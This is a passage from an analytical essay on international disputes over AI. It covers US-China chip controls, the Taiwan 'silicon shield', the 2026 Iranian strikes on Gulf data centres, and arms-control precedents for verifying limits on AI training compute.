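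The most useful comparison is between two Chinese responses to American chip controls. In December 2024 China answered new controls with its minerals ban, but in November 2026 it answered the rule on rented chips with only a threat and kept the ban suspended. The rivals were the same, China still had its minerals, and the main issues in the dispute hadn't obviously changed. But by 2026 the two governments had a wider truce to lose, and both leaders wanted a successful summit.

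This suggests that leaders' need for a truce can matter more than the issue. It isn't proof, because the American president had changed and the two rules covered different things. Beijing may also be waiting, since the suspension is temporary.

Only one of the six disputes has reached retaliation, so any feature unique to it will seem to explain the retaliation perfectly. For example, that dispute, over chips, is the only one in the table about hardware, but this is not enough to show that hardware causes retaliation. The United States is a principal party in four of the six disputes and might yet become involved in the Australian case, so the list reflects American policy at least as much as it reflects AI.

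No AI dispute has yet led to military force, but this is not reassuring, because the six disputes on the list have together lasted only roughly ten years. If each year carried a 3% risk of a militarised clash, about average for the claims that Hensel and colleagues studied, the chance of ten years without one would be 74%. Even at 5% a year, it would be 60%. The list may also miss covert action, since a government that sabotages a rival's training run will try to hide it, and the victim may prefer to keep quiet.

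### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. On the territorial index it would score at least 8 out of 12, since each side would get a point for strategic location, population, homeland and identity. That puts it in the group where 53% of claims led to a threat or use of force and 40% to deaths. These rates can't be used to estimate how likely a war is now, because the Taiwan claim is already among the cases they count. China and Taiwan fought over small islands near the Chinese coast in the 1950s.

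The dispute over Taiwan also has the combination that Rasler and Thompson warn about. China and Taiwan are rivals, close neighbours across a strait, and divided over sovereignty. The United States is also China's rival and might fight to defend the island. The dispute over AI chips involves rivalry but no shared border or contested land.

Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons of identity, security and the standing of the Communist Party, not for its chip factories. Its claim dates from 1949, and TSMC, the company that owns the leading factories, was founded in 1987. China would still claim the island if TSMC moved every machine to Arizona. The factories would add nothing to the territorial index, which counts only natural resources.

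But chips can change how much each side would lose in a war. In the earlier bargaining model, each side lost 10 by fighting, and both preferred any deal that gave state A between 50 and 70 to war. Suppose A is China, B is Taiwan, and a war would also destroy chip factories that both need, raising each side's loss to 20. China would then accept as little as 40, and Taiwan would concede up to 80. Some people in Taiwan call the protection these factories provide a "silicon shield".

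American chip controls could weaken that shield. If China can't buy the best chips, it would lose less if the factories were destroyed. With China's loss back at 10 and Taiwan's still at 20, China would demand at least 50, so the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 40 to 30. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan and would also lose a lot of other trade.

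Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would be unlikely to give China a working supply of chips, because the factories depend on Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers who might leave or refuse to cooperate. A more plausible motive is to deny the chips to the United States, and it becomes stronger if Chinese leaders come to believe that American companies are close to a decisive lead. This is the argument for preventive attack, and it would add to China's existing desire to control the island.

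AI could therefore influence when a war over Taiwan began without being the reason for the territorial claim. A researcher using the older data sets would classify that war as territorial, and it would count as further evidence that territorial disputes are likely to escalate. The data would not show any role that chips had played.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Data centres came under attack in the 2026 Iran war, though the war was not about them. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On 2 March Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, said that strikes had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged buildings, cut power and started fires,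 and the water used to put out the fires did further damage.

Iran's target is less certain. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and linked it to the site's support for the enemy's military. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the American military does run some of its work on AWS, including intelligence functions that use Anthropic's model Claude. But AWS said that a drone landed nearby, which could also mean that Iran missed or was attacking something else, and Fars had reason to present any damage as intended.

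Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said that they had destroyed an Amazon centre in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In another statement, reported in NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*, they called it an "intelligence data centre" that played a major role for the American military. On 21 July they said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in the country. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared.

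Amazon's later account casts some doubt on the July claim. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, drawing on Reuters, reports that by September the company had given up trying to restore its Bahrain facilities and one of its three zones in the Emirates. AWS said the Bahrain region had become unavailable after disruption to a second zone in April. The July missiles may have hit something, but Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain had already stopped working by then.

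The damage of early March and the loss of the Bahrain region are well established, but Iran's intentions and its later successes are not. Even if every Iranian claim is true, compute was a target in this war, not the issue being fought over. The Guards justified their attacks by citing assassinations and the site's military use. Neither is a demand about who may build or use advanced AI, and destroying every data centre in the Gulf would not have removed Iran's reasons for fighting.

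The case for calling AI an issue would be stronger if Iran had struck the same buildings in peacetime, or had offered to spare them once the American military stopped using them for AI. Without either, the Bahrain site was a military target, roughly as a radar station is. An open strike on a data centre is on the top rung of the ladder, so ranking AI disputes by what was attacked would put this one first, even though it wasn't a dispute over AI.

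The attacks provide some evidence about whether a preventive attack could work. AWS builds its services to survive the loss of a data centre, but the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and was more than the design could withstand. Six months later, AWS could promise only an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Yet most customers had moved their work to other regions before the April failure, so the attacker destroyed equipment without stopping most of the work. A company training a very large model might find it harder to move, because it would need thousands of free chips in one place.

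According to The Times of Israel, the United Arab Emirates is revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed sites, underground halls and blast-resistant buildings. These changes would make the project more resilient and harder for a worried rival to stop.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Kempkey and colleagues argue that researchers who study AI and war pay too little attention to "non-great-power conflict", meaning any war that isn't between great powers, including civil wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They think such conflicts could raise the risk of war between great powers by drawing them in on opposite sides, damaging trust between them, and speeding up an arms race by serving as testing grounds for military AI.

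For the most direct route to a great-power war, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers back opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm the crisis fail. If great powers take opposing sides in 20% of smaller conflicts, serious pressure follows in 10% of those, and diplomacy fails in 5% of those, one conflict in 1,000 leads to a great-power war. If diplomacy fails in 10% of crises instead, the risk doubles, even though diplomats still succeed nine times out of ten. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Kempkey and colleagues worry so much about anything that makes crises harder to manage.

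AI could do this in several ways. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship for a local target. Faked videos could confuse leaders about what happened, and faster weapons could leave them less time to find out. AI might also improve early warning and communication, and Kempkey and colleagues accept that this could offset some of the danger or even reverse it. They judge it "somewhat likely" that this route raises the risk, but think the increase may be small.

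The Cold War is the obvious objection. The paper counts dozens of proxy conflicts in those years but no direct war between the superpowers. It argues that the danger was high but leaders managed it, sometimes barely. As evidence, it cites a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In 41% of them, the promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

The fact that no proxy conflict led to a superpower war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If there were 40 such conflicts and each had a 2% chance of leading to a superpower war, the chance of seeing none would still have been 45%. A risk as high as 7% each would be hard to reconcile with the record, because the chance of seeing none would then be only about 5%.

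The figure of zero holds only for war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Korea, Chinese and American armies fought each other for more than two years in a war that began between two smaller states. The Correlates of War Project counts China as a major power from 1950, so by that standard a local conflict did become a great-power war between China and the United States, which are now in a dispute over chips.

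The paper's modern examples are uneven. Chinese pressure on Philippine ships in the South China Sea is a good one, because the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. Its claim that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time is doubtful. In their 1971 war, the Soviet Union backed India, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal in support of Pakistan.

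The argument still matters for AI disputes because it means that the United States and China could fight over something unrelated to chips or models. Researchers would probably record a collision near a Philippine reef as a maritime dispute, but the two countries' dispute over AI could make the crisis harder to contain if each government believed the other was seeking a decisive advantage.

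## What verification can settle

In a crisis of that kind, each government would want to know what the other was really doing with AI. Verification could reveal part of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as giving one party "greater confidence that another is following the agreed-upon rules".

Verification lets each side check whether the other is complying and, if it works quickly, leaves time to respond to a breach. For example, if Tarsian engineers find a new link between Orland's AI system and the cross-border power lines, Tarsia can disconnect its own grid before anyone uses the link to cause a blackout. But verification doesn't change what the parties want, so it can't satisfy a state that minds being second.

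### Information and time

Fearon considered three reasons why two states might fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting: private information, commitment problems and stakes they can't divide. Verification most directly addresses private information, but only the part that inspectors can observe, such as how many missiles a state has. Inspectors can't measure how much a government would endure to get its way.

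Some information also loses its value once its owner reveals it. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had used it to plan an effective attack. Explaining the plan might have made the Russians more willing to compromise, but would also have helped them defeat it.

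Inspectors can do little to settle a dispute over something two states can't divide. The states could agree to draw lots for it, but if the loser went to war anyway, the breach would be obvious without inspection.

Verification can ease a commitment problem only if inspectors can detect cheating before the cheater gains an advantage, with enough time left for the other side to act. In the earlier two-period example, A attacked if B's AI was going to cut A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.1, because A couldn't rely on B's promises about the future. Verification can't make B keep those promises, and learning that B has broken them hardly helps A once B is strong. But B could promise not to build the AI at all, and inspectors could check this while A's chance of winning was still close to 0.6.

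Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project takes twelve months, the chance that it stays hidden to the end is about 7%. If it takes three months, the chance is 51%. If a rival state needs six months to respond, inspectors must find the twelve-month project within the first six months, and the chance that they fail is 26%.

A government that detects a breach may still do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. It also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. That is a good reason not to expect too much from arms control, but enemies can still gain by avoiding an expensive arms race. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other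 on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact needs neither trust nor shared values if each side can make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough.

### What inspectors learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a model of why states don't simply let inspectors in. In the model, monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack.

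If B gains 60 by cheating successfully and loses 20 if it is caught, it no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of getting caught reaches 75%. Monitoring therefore needn't be perfect, but it has to improve as the reward for cheating grows. If successful cheating gained B 980 and the loss stayed at 20, the chance of getting caught would have to be 98%. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. A limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power more under a limit of zero.

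Now suppose that the inspections needed to reach 75% would also show A the gaps in B's air defences. A might then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, and it can't credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. B expects this and refuses the inspections. The two states may end up in an arms race even though both would have preferred a limit. The problem is greater for states with relatively small forces (Weisiger, *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*), because an inspector who finds five missile launchers may have found all of them.

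Without this trade-off between transparency and security, the model always produces a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. This is consistent with the rule about timing because Coe and Vaynman build in early warning by assuming that B can do only a modest amount of arming before A next has a chance to detect it.

They test the theory on three sets of cases. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also needed to question the security office that had concealed the weapons and that also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings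 of his meetings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have admitted the inspectors and avoided the 2003 war. This is plausible but too confident, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

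Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so any limit would have required inspections. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that inspections at home would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

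During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly agreed to limit only weapons they could count without inspections. They accepted inspectors when they thought the risk to their secrets was small.

These arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off matters. But the figure doesn't show how often the trade-off was the decisive obstacle, because each negotiation also faced other obstacles.

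### Weapons that look like ordinary goods

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains how the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look is likely to reveal other secrets when the technology is widely used. Agreement should be hardest when both are true, a combination the paper calls the "dead zone".

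To test this, they listed all 24 technologies that states had used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both dimensions and studied the attempts to control it.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
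| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, either narrow or with inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many limits, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | No agreements except a flawed ban on biological weapons |

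The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear sites are largely separate from the rest of a country's military and industry, so a visit reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would make an attack less likely.

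Arms control in space provides better evidence because the technology changed while the two main rivals stayed the same. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification, since American officials thought their intelligence services could detect a violation. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and many more military and commercial users depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American capabilities.

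The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 badly damaged relations, and the last ones failed while the same governments were agreeing to inspect each other's missiles. It is therefore hard to blame these failures on hostility alone.

Vaynman and Volpe both designed the categories and decided which technologies belonged in them, which weakens their study. The dead zone contains only five cases, and governments have had little time to negotiate about drones or cyber weapons. But they left out components such as microprocessors, most of which would have fallen in the dead zone and made their theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

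### The battleship treaty

Verification seems best suited to security issues, because evidence about what a rival is doing can reduce fear. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 partly supports this. It limited American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000.

The powers could check these limits without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought only a large one mattered. The treaty and its successor held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

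Many Japanese officers resented the lower rank that the ratio implied. They also objected on military grounds, because naval planners thought Japan needed 70% of American strength to defend itself and the treaty allowed it 60%. As compensation, the United States and Britain had agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as the other two powers. Britain suggested recognising Japan's equal status in principle if Japan would promise to keep its fleet smaller. This was close to the rank test, because it offered Japan recognition without more ships. Japan refused and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936.

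Status can't be the whole explanation, then, unless Japanese leaders thought that only an equal fleet would prove equal rank. Coe and Vaynman attribute Japan's departure to political change and don't discuss rank. Verification worked as intended, but Japan no longer wanted the agreement and could leave openly instead of cheating.

### Missile treaties between ideological enemies

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences and freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. They still opposed each other's form of government and didn't need the same reasons for signing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued more than one of them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

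In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Americans demanded inspections of missile sites and civilian space-launch sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Washington no longer thought it needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles. American analysts could already identify the main Soviet space-launch sites in 1962, but the civilian programme used the same rockets and launch facilities as the military. By 1971 the military kept its missiles in hardened silos, and civilian rockets had become larger and looked different. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellite photographs help only if analysts can tell military missiles from civilian rockets.

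Politics had also changed, because the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces and each side could destroy the other. According to War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity, and a race for a lasting AI monopoly may lack this basis for restraint.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were relatively small and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night to avoid satellites, so the two sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors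 into factories that held secrets such as stealth technology.

Between 1985 and 1987 the two sides found a safer method. The United States proposed that inspectors monitor only one production site, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors waited outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American production in Utah.

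The weapons changed between 1972 and 1987, which made inspections necessary, and negotiators then made the inspections less dangerous. The Soviet leadership also changed when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from political change at home can help rivals reach arms control agreements, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Gorbachev was also moving away from communist orthodoxy, so the 1987 INF treaty is weak evidence that ideological enemies can agree. The 1972 agreements are better evidence because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who signed them, had made no comparable change. Inspections were also not the only problem in the first INF talks, which the Soviets walked out of in November 1983 when new American missiles arrived in Western Europe.

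Verified agreements can still end. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019, so detecting a breach didn't produce a quick response. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, a later nuclear treaty. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that both treaties had made East-West relations more stable and predictable.

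### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Although these weapons are a security issue, the treaty has no inspection system.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required few changes from the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969 because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

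Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. This is the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. A laboratory can use the same microbes and equipment for medicine or weapons, and biotechnology companies have secrets that inspectors could steal.

By contrast, governments agreed to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with limits that protected companies. Chemical weapons raise a similar security issue, and chemical companies also worried about their secrets. But the weapons were a small, separate part of most armed forces, so inspections exposed less about other military capabilities. Syria, which joined in 2013, never gave a full account of its weapons, but inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles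 that members declared.

### What type and technology each explain

The verified agreements among these precedents all concern security. This supports the idea that verification works by reducing fear, but less than it seems to, because these are arms control agreements and governments usually limit weapons for security reasons. A study of arms control will include few attempts to settle status disputes through inspections, so it can't show how often such attempts would fail.

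Even when security disputes are of much the same type, the technology makes a large difference because it affects how well an agreement can be verified. Washington and Moscow failed to freeze their missiles in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved and military missiles had become easier to recognise. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit but couldn't agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons once ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons. International inspectors check compliance with the ban on chemical weapons, but there is no such inspectorate for biological weapons.

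Battleships were about as easy to count in 1936 as they had been when the naval treaty was signed in 1922, but Japan wanted a different agreement. Technology largely determines whether states can verify a limit. Whether a verified limit will satisfy them also depends on what is at stake, and knowing that a dispute concerns security isn't enough to predict whether it will be settled.

Observers can sometimes verify promises about ideology too. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union promised to respect human rights. Soviet citizens formed groups to record violations, and the authorities jailed many of their members. Plenty of evidence showed that the government was breaking its promise, but this didn't settle the dispute over how it should treat its people.

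### Other ways to settle rank and ideology

Nixon and Brezhnev dealt with status and ideology in a separate document at their 1972 summit. In it, they agreed that their different ideologies need not prevent normal relations based on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage". The Soviet Union valued an American president's signature on that sentence because it recognised the country as an equal.

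Recognition doesn't require inspectors because governments give it in public. But a government can also take it back. By the end of the 1970s, Americans and Soviets were accusing each other of breaking the principles they had signed, and the document had no agreed way to decide who was right.

Rules that treat states equally can settle narrower disputes over rank. In London in 1661, followers of the French and Spanish ambassadors fought in the street over whose coach should go first in a procession, and several people died. In 1815 European governments agreed to rank ambassadors by the date on which they officially announced their arrival. A king could then let another country's ambassador go first without admitting that his own country was inferior. Such a rule can satisfy a state that wants equal treatment, but not one that insists on being first.

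The form of an agreement may also matter in talks about AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the planned AI dialogue with the United States as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. China may have wanted the recognition that comes with formal talks between equals, or it may only have wanted to hold Washington to its promise.

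The usual alternative to victory in an ideological dispute is an agreement not to interfere. The treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648 let Catholics and Protestants in much of the Holy Roman Empire keep the churches they had held at the start of 1624. Neither side had to accept the other's beliefs. Because the rule depended on a date, people could check whether a ruler was obeying it. Verification can therefore help with an ideological settlement once the parties have agreed on a rule that doesn't require either to give up its beliefs.

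Non-interference is harder when ideas cross borders easily. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations, which it accused of interfering in its affairs, while Western governments defended the broadcasts as free speech. Both sides could verify that the stations were on the air, but they disagreed about whether the broadcasts counted as interference.

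## Verifying limits on AI, and which disputes that would settle

A promise to develop AI responsibly would be as hard to check as a promise not to interfere, because each government would judge its own conduct responsible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims that another country can check. The paper's twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November.

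### Five promises and their evidence

The table lists five promises that are specific enough to discuss, though not all of them are easy to check.

| Promise | Evidence that a state is keeping it | What the evidence could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computing | Chip counts, power use, records of what the chips computed | Training methods, business plans, perhaps weights |
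| Declared locations for all advanced chips | A register, location checks, visits | Military computing sites and targets for sabotage |
| Testing before release | Test results, and proof that the released model is the one tested | Dangerous abilities, and what a government's tests miss |
| Notice of serious incidents | Reports, compared with what victims notice | Weak defences and failures of control |
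| Human control of nuclear weapons | Little beyond official statements and exercises | How a state would order a nuclear strike |

Researchers often start with a cap on training because computing is easier to measure than danger. An ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of AI is safe. Scher and Thiergart think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so they use a limit on training compute as a proxy. This proxy has gaps, because a developer could gain capability while staying under the cap by distilling a bigger model or letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

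Testing addresses danger more directly, but the tests are still poor. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, says it is hard to evaluate what the most advanced models can do, though tests might catch up if an agreement slowed progress. A test can prove that a model is able to write attack code, but a model that fails might still succeed if someone else found a better way of asking.

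A developer could also test one model and release another. One of the claims that Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* would like governments to be able to check is that the model running on a set of chips is the same one that passed the tests. A hash makes this possible. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an inspector can compare two sets of weights without reading either. (Amodo develops verification tools, so it has an interest in the demand for them.)

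China already makes developers register and test their models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that China has done this without dramatically slowing innovation, and that China and the United States would both gain from sharing what they learn about testing. But sharing has limits, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge.

The promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons is the hardest to check, because no government will let a rival examine the software in its command system. It may also need the least checking, because a leader who lets a machine launch missiles gives up control of his most important decision, and so has his own reason to keep the promise whatever the other side does.

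### Counting and locating chips

A chip register would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and data centre. Few factories make these chips, so officials could enter each one as it left the factory and update the entry with every sale. The register would be weakest for chips already smuggled, and it would need Chinese cooperation to cover Huawei's chips.

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware, and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. It can't be in Beijing, since a reply from there would take more than 40 milliseconds.

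A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. If he unplugs the chip, the server can show only that the replies have stopped. A skilled engineer might also extract the chip's secret key and reply from somewhere else.

Inspectors can visit the data centre to find out whether a silent chip has broken or been removed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the equipment by hand. The article compares carrying out a secret training run under this system to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems right for a data centre the inspectors know about, but not for a hidden one, where no inspector would be present.

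Power use can help reveal hidden data centres. Ten thousand H100 chips and their cooling need roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. A government could hide this demand behind a large factory such as an aluminium smelter, which can use twenty times as much power, although satellites may pick up the cooling equipment.

At a known site, power meters show how hard the chips are working, and network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, show how much data the chips exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could therefore limit the capacity of the cables between groups of chips, which would make a large training run very slow without anyone having to read the traffic.

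### Finding out what the chips compute

To check the size of a declared training run, inspectors need records. The developer could save a snapshot of the model every few hours and give the inspectors a hash of each. Later they would pick one stretch of the run at random, repeat it from its first snapshot using the recorded data, and see whether the result closely matched the next snapshot. It may not match exactly, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. The inspectors could do this on computers inside the data centre, so that the weights never have to leave.

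The records also have to account for all the time the chips were running. If the meters show that 10,000 chips ran for thirty days and the records cover only twenty-five, the developer has to explain what the chips were doing for the other five.

*If you can't trust then verify* describes an audit for models already in use. The inspectors' equipment sends home a hash and a signature for every output, and the operator can compute the same hash to make sure nothing else is leaving the building. The operator keeps each input, typically a user's prompt, for an agreed time. Thousands of times a day, the inspectors choose an output to audit. They can then have the declared model process the stored input again and see whether it produces the same output.

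Such sampling can be powerful. Suppose one output in 1,000 comes from forbidden work, and inspectors audit 1,000 outputs a day at random and always recognise a bad one. The chance that they miss the cheating is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, on any one day, but less than 0.1% over a week. The audit can't detect work whose results leave by another route, such as on a disk that someone carries out.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong also calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong points out that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But for large models, producing such a proof still takes far more computing than the work it proves.

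Governments would also keep spying on each other under any agreement. Spying needs no permission, so it is a natural way to look for undeclared sites. Employees could also reveal secret projects. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software records and hardware checks, and warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside oversight. If a secret project needs 100 people and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. But an employee in Hangzhou who told a foreign government about such a project would risk an espionage charge, and an employee in California might too.

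Shih and colleagues group verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. Combining them is useful because they fail in different ways. An inspector can take a bribe, and a mathematical proof covers only declared work. Shih and colleagues also caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so a treaty signed today would have to rely mostly on the simpler ones.

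### A hidden cluster

This example is illustrative, and its detection rate is invented. A government has promised not to train any model with 10^26 operations or more, but secretly sets out to do so with 10,000 hidden chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they perform

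10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second,

and they need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^26.

In that time the other side carries out five independent inspections, each with a 30% chance of finding the cluster. The chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

The government can lower its chance of being caught by finishing the run sooner. With 40,000 chips, the run takes 72 days. If inspectors come about every 58 days, they would inspect once in that time and have a 30% chance of detecting it, though a cluster that needs four times as much power should be easier to find.

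Better algorithms also shorten the run, because they let a developer produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. If they halve the computing required, the original 10,000 chips finish in 145 days, and two inspections have a 51% chance of finding them. Using 40,000 chips instead, the run takes 36 days and could end before any inspector arrives. A larger problem is that the model would now need only 5 × 10^25 operations, which the cap allows, so the government could train it without cheating. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

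The 83% also depends on the inspections being independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the cluster is somewhere the inspectors never look, such as a military base closed to them, and that otherwise each inspection has a 60% chance of finding it. The average chance per inspection is still 30%, but five inspections now find the cluster only about 49% of the time, because repeated visits to the wrong places don't help. Money may therefore be better spent on new sources of information than on more frequent visits.

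An inspection may find the cluster too late to be useful. If the rival needs 100 days to respond, only the first three inspections come early enough, and they have a 66% chance of finding the cluster, even if they are independent.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China sets a limit on AI that inspectors could check in this way. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ little except in what they call the technology.

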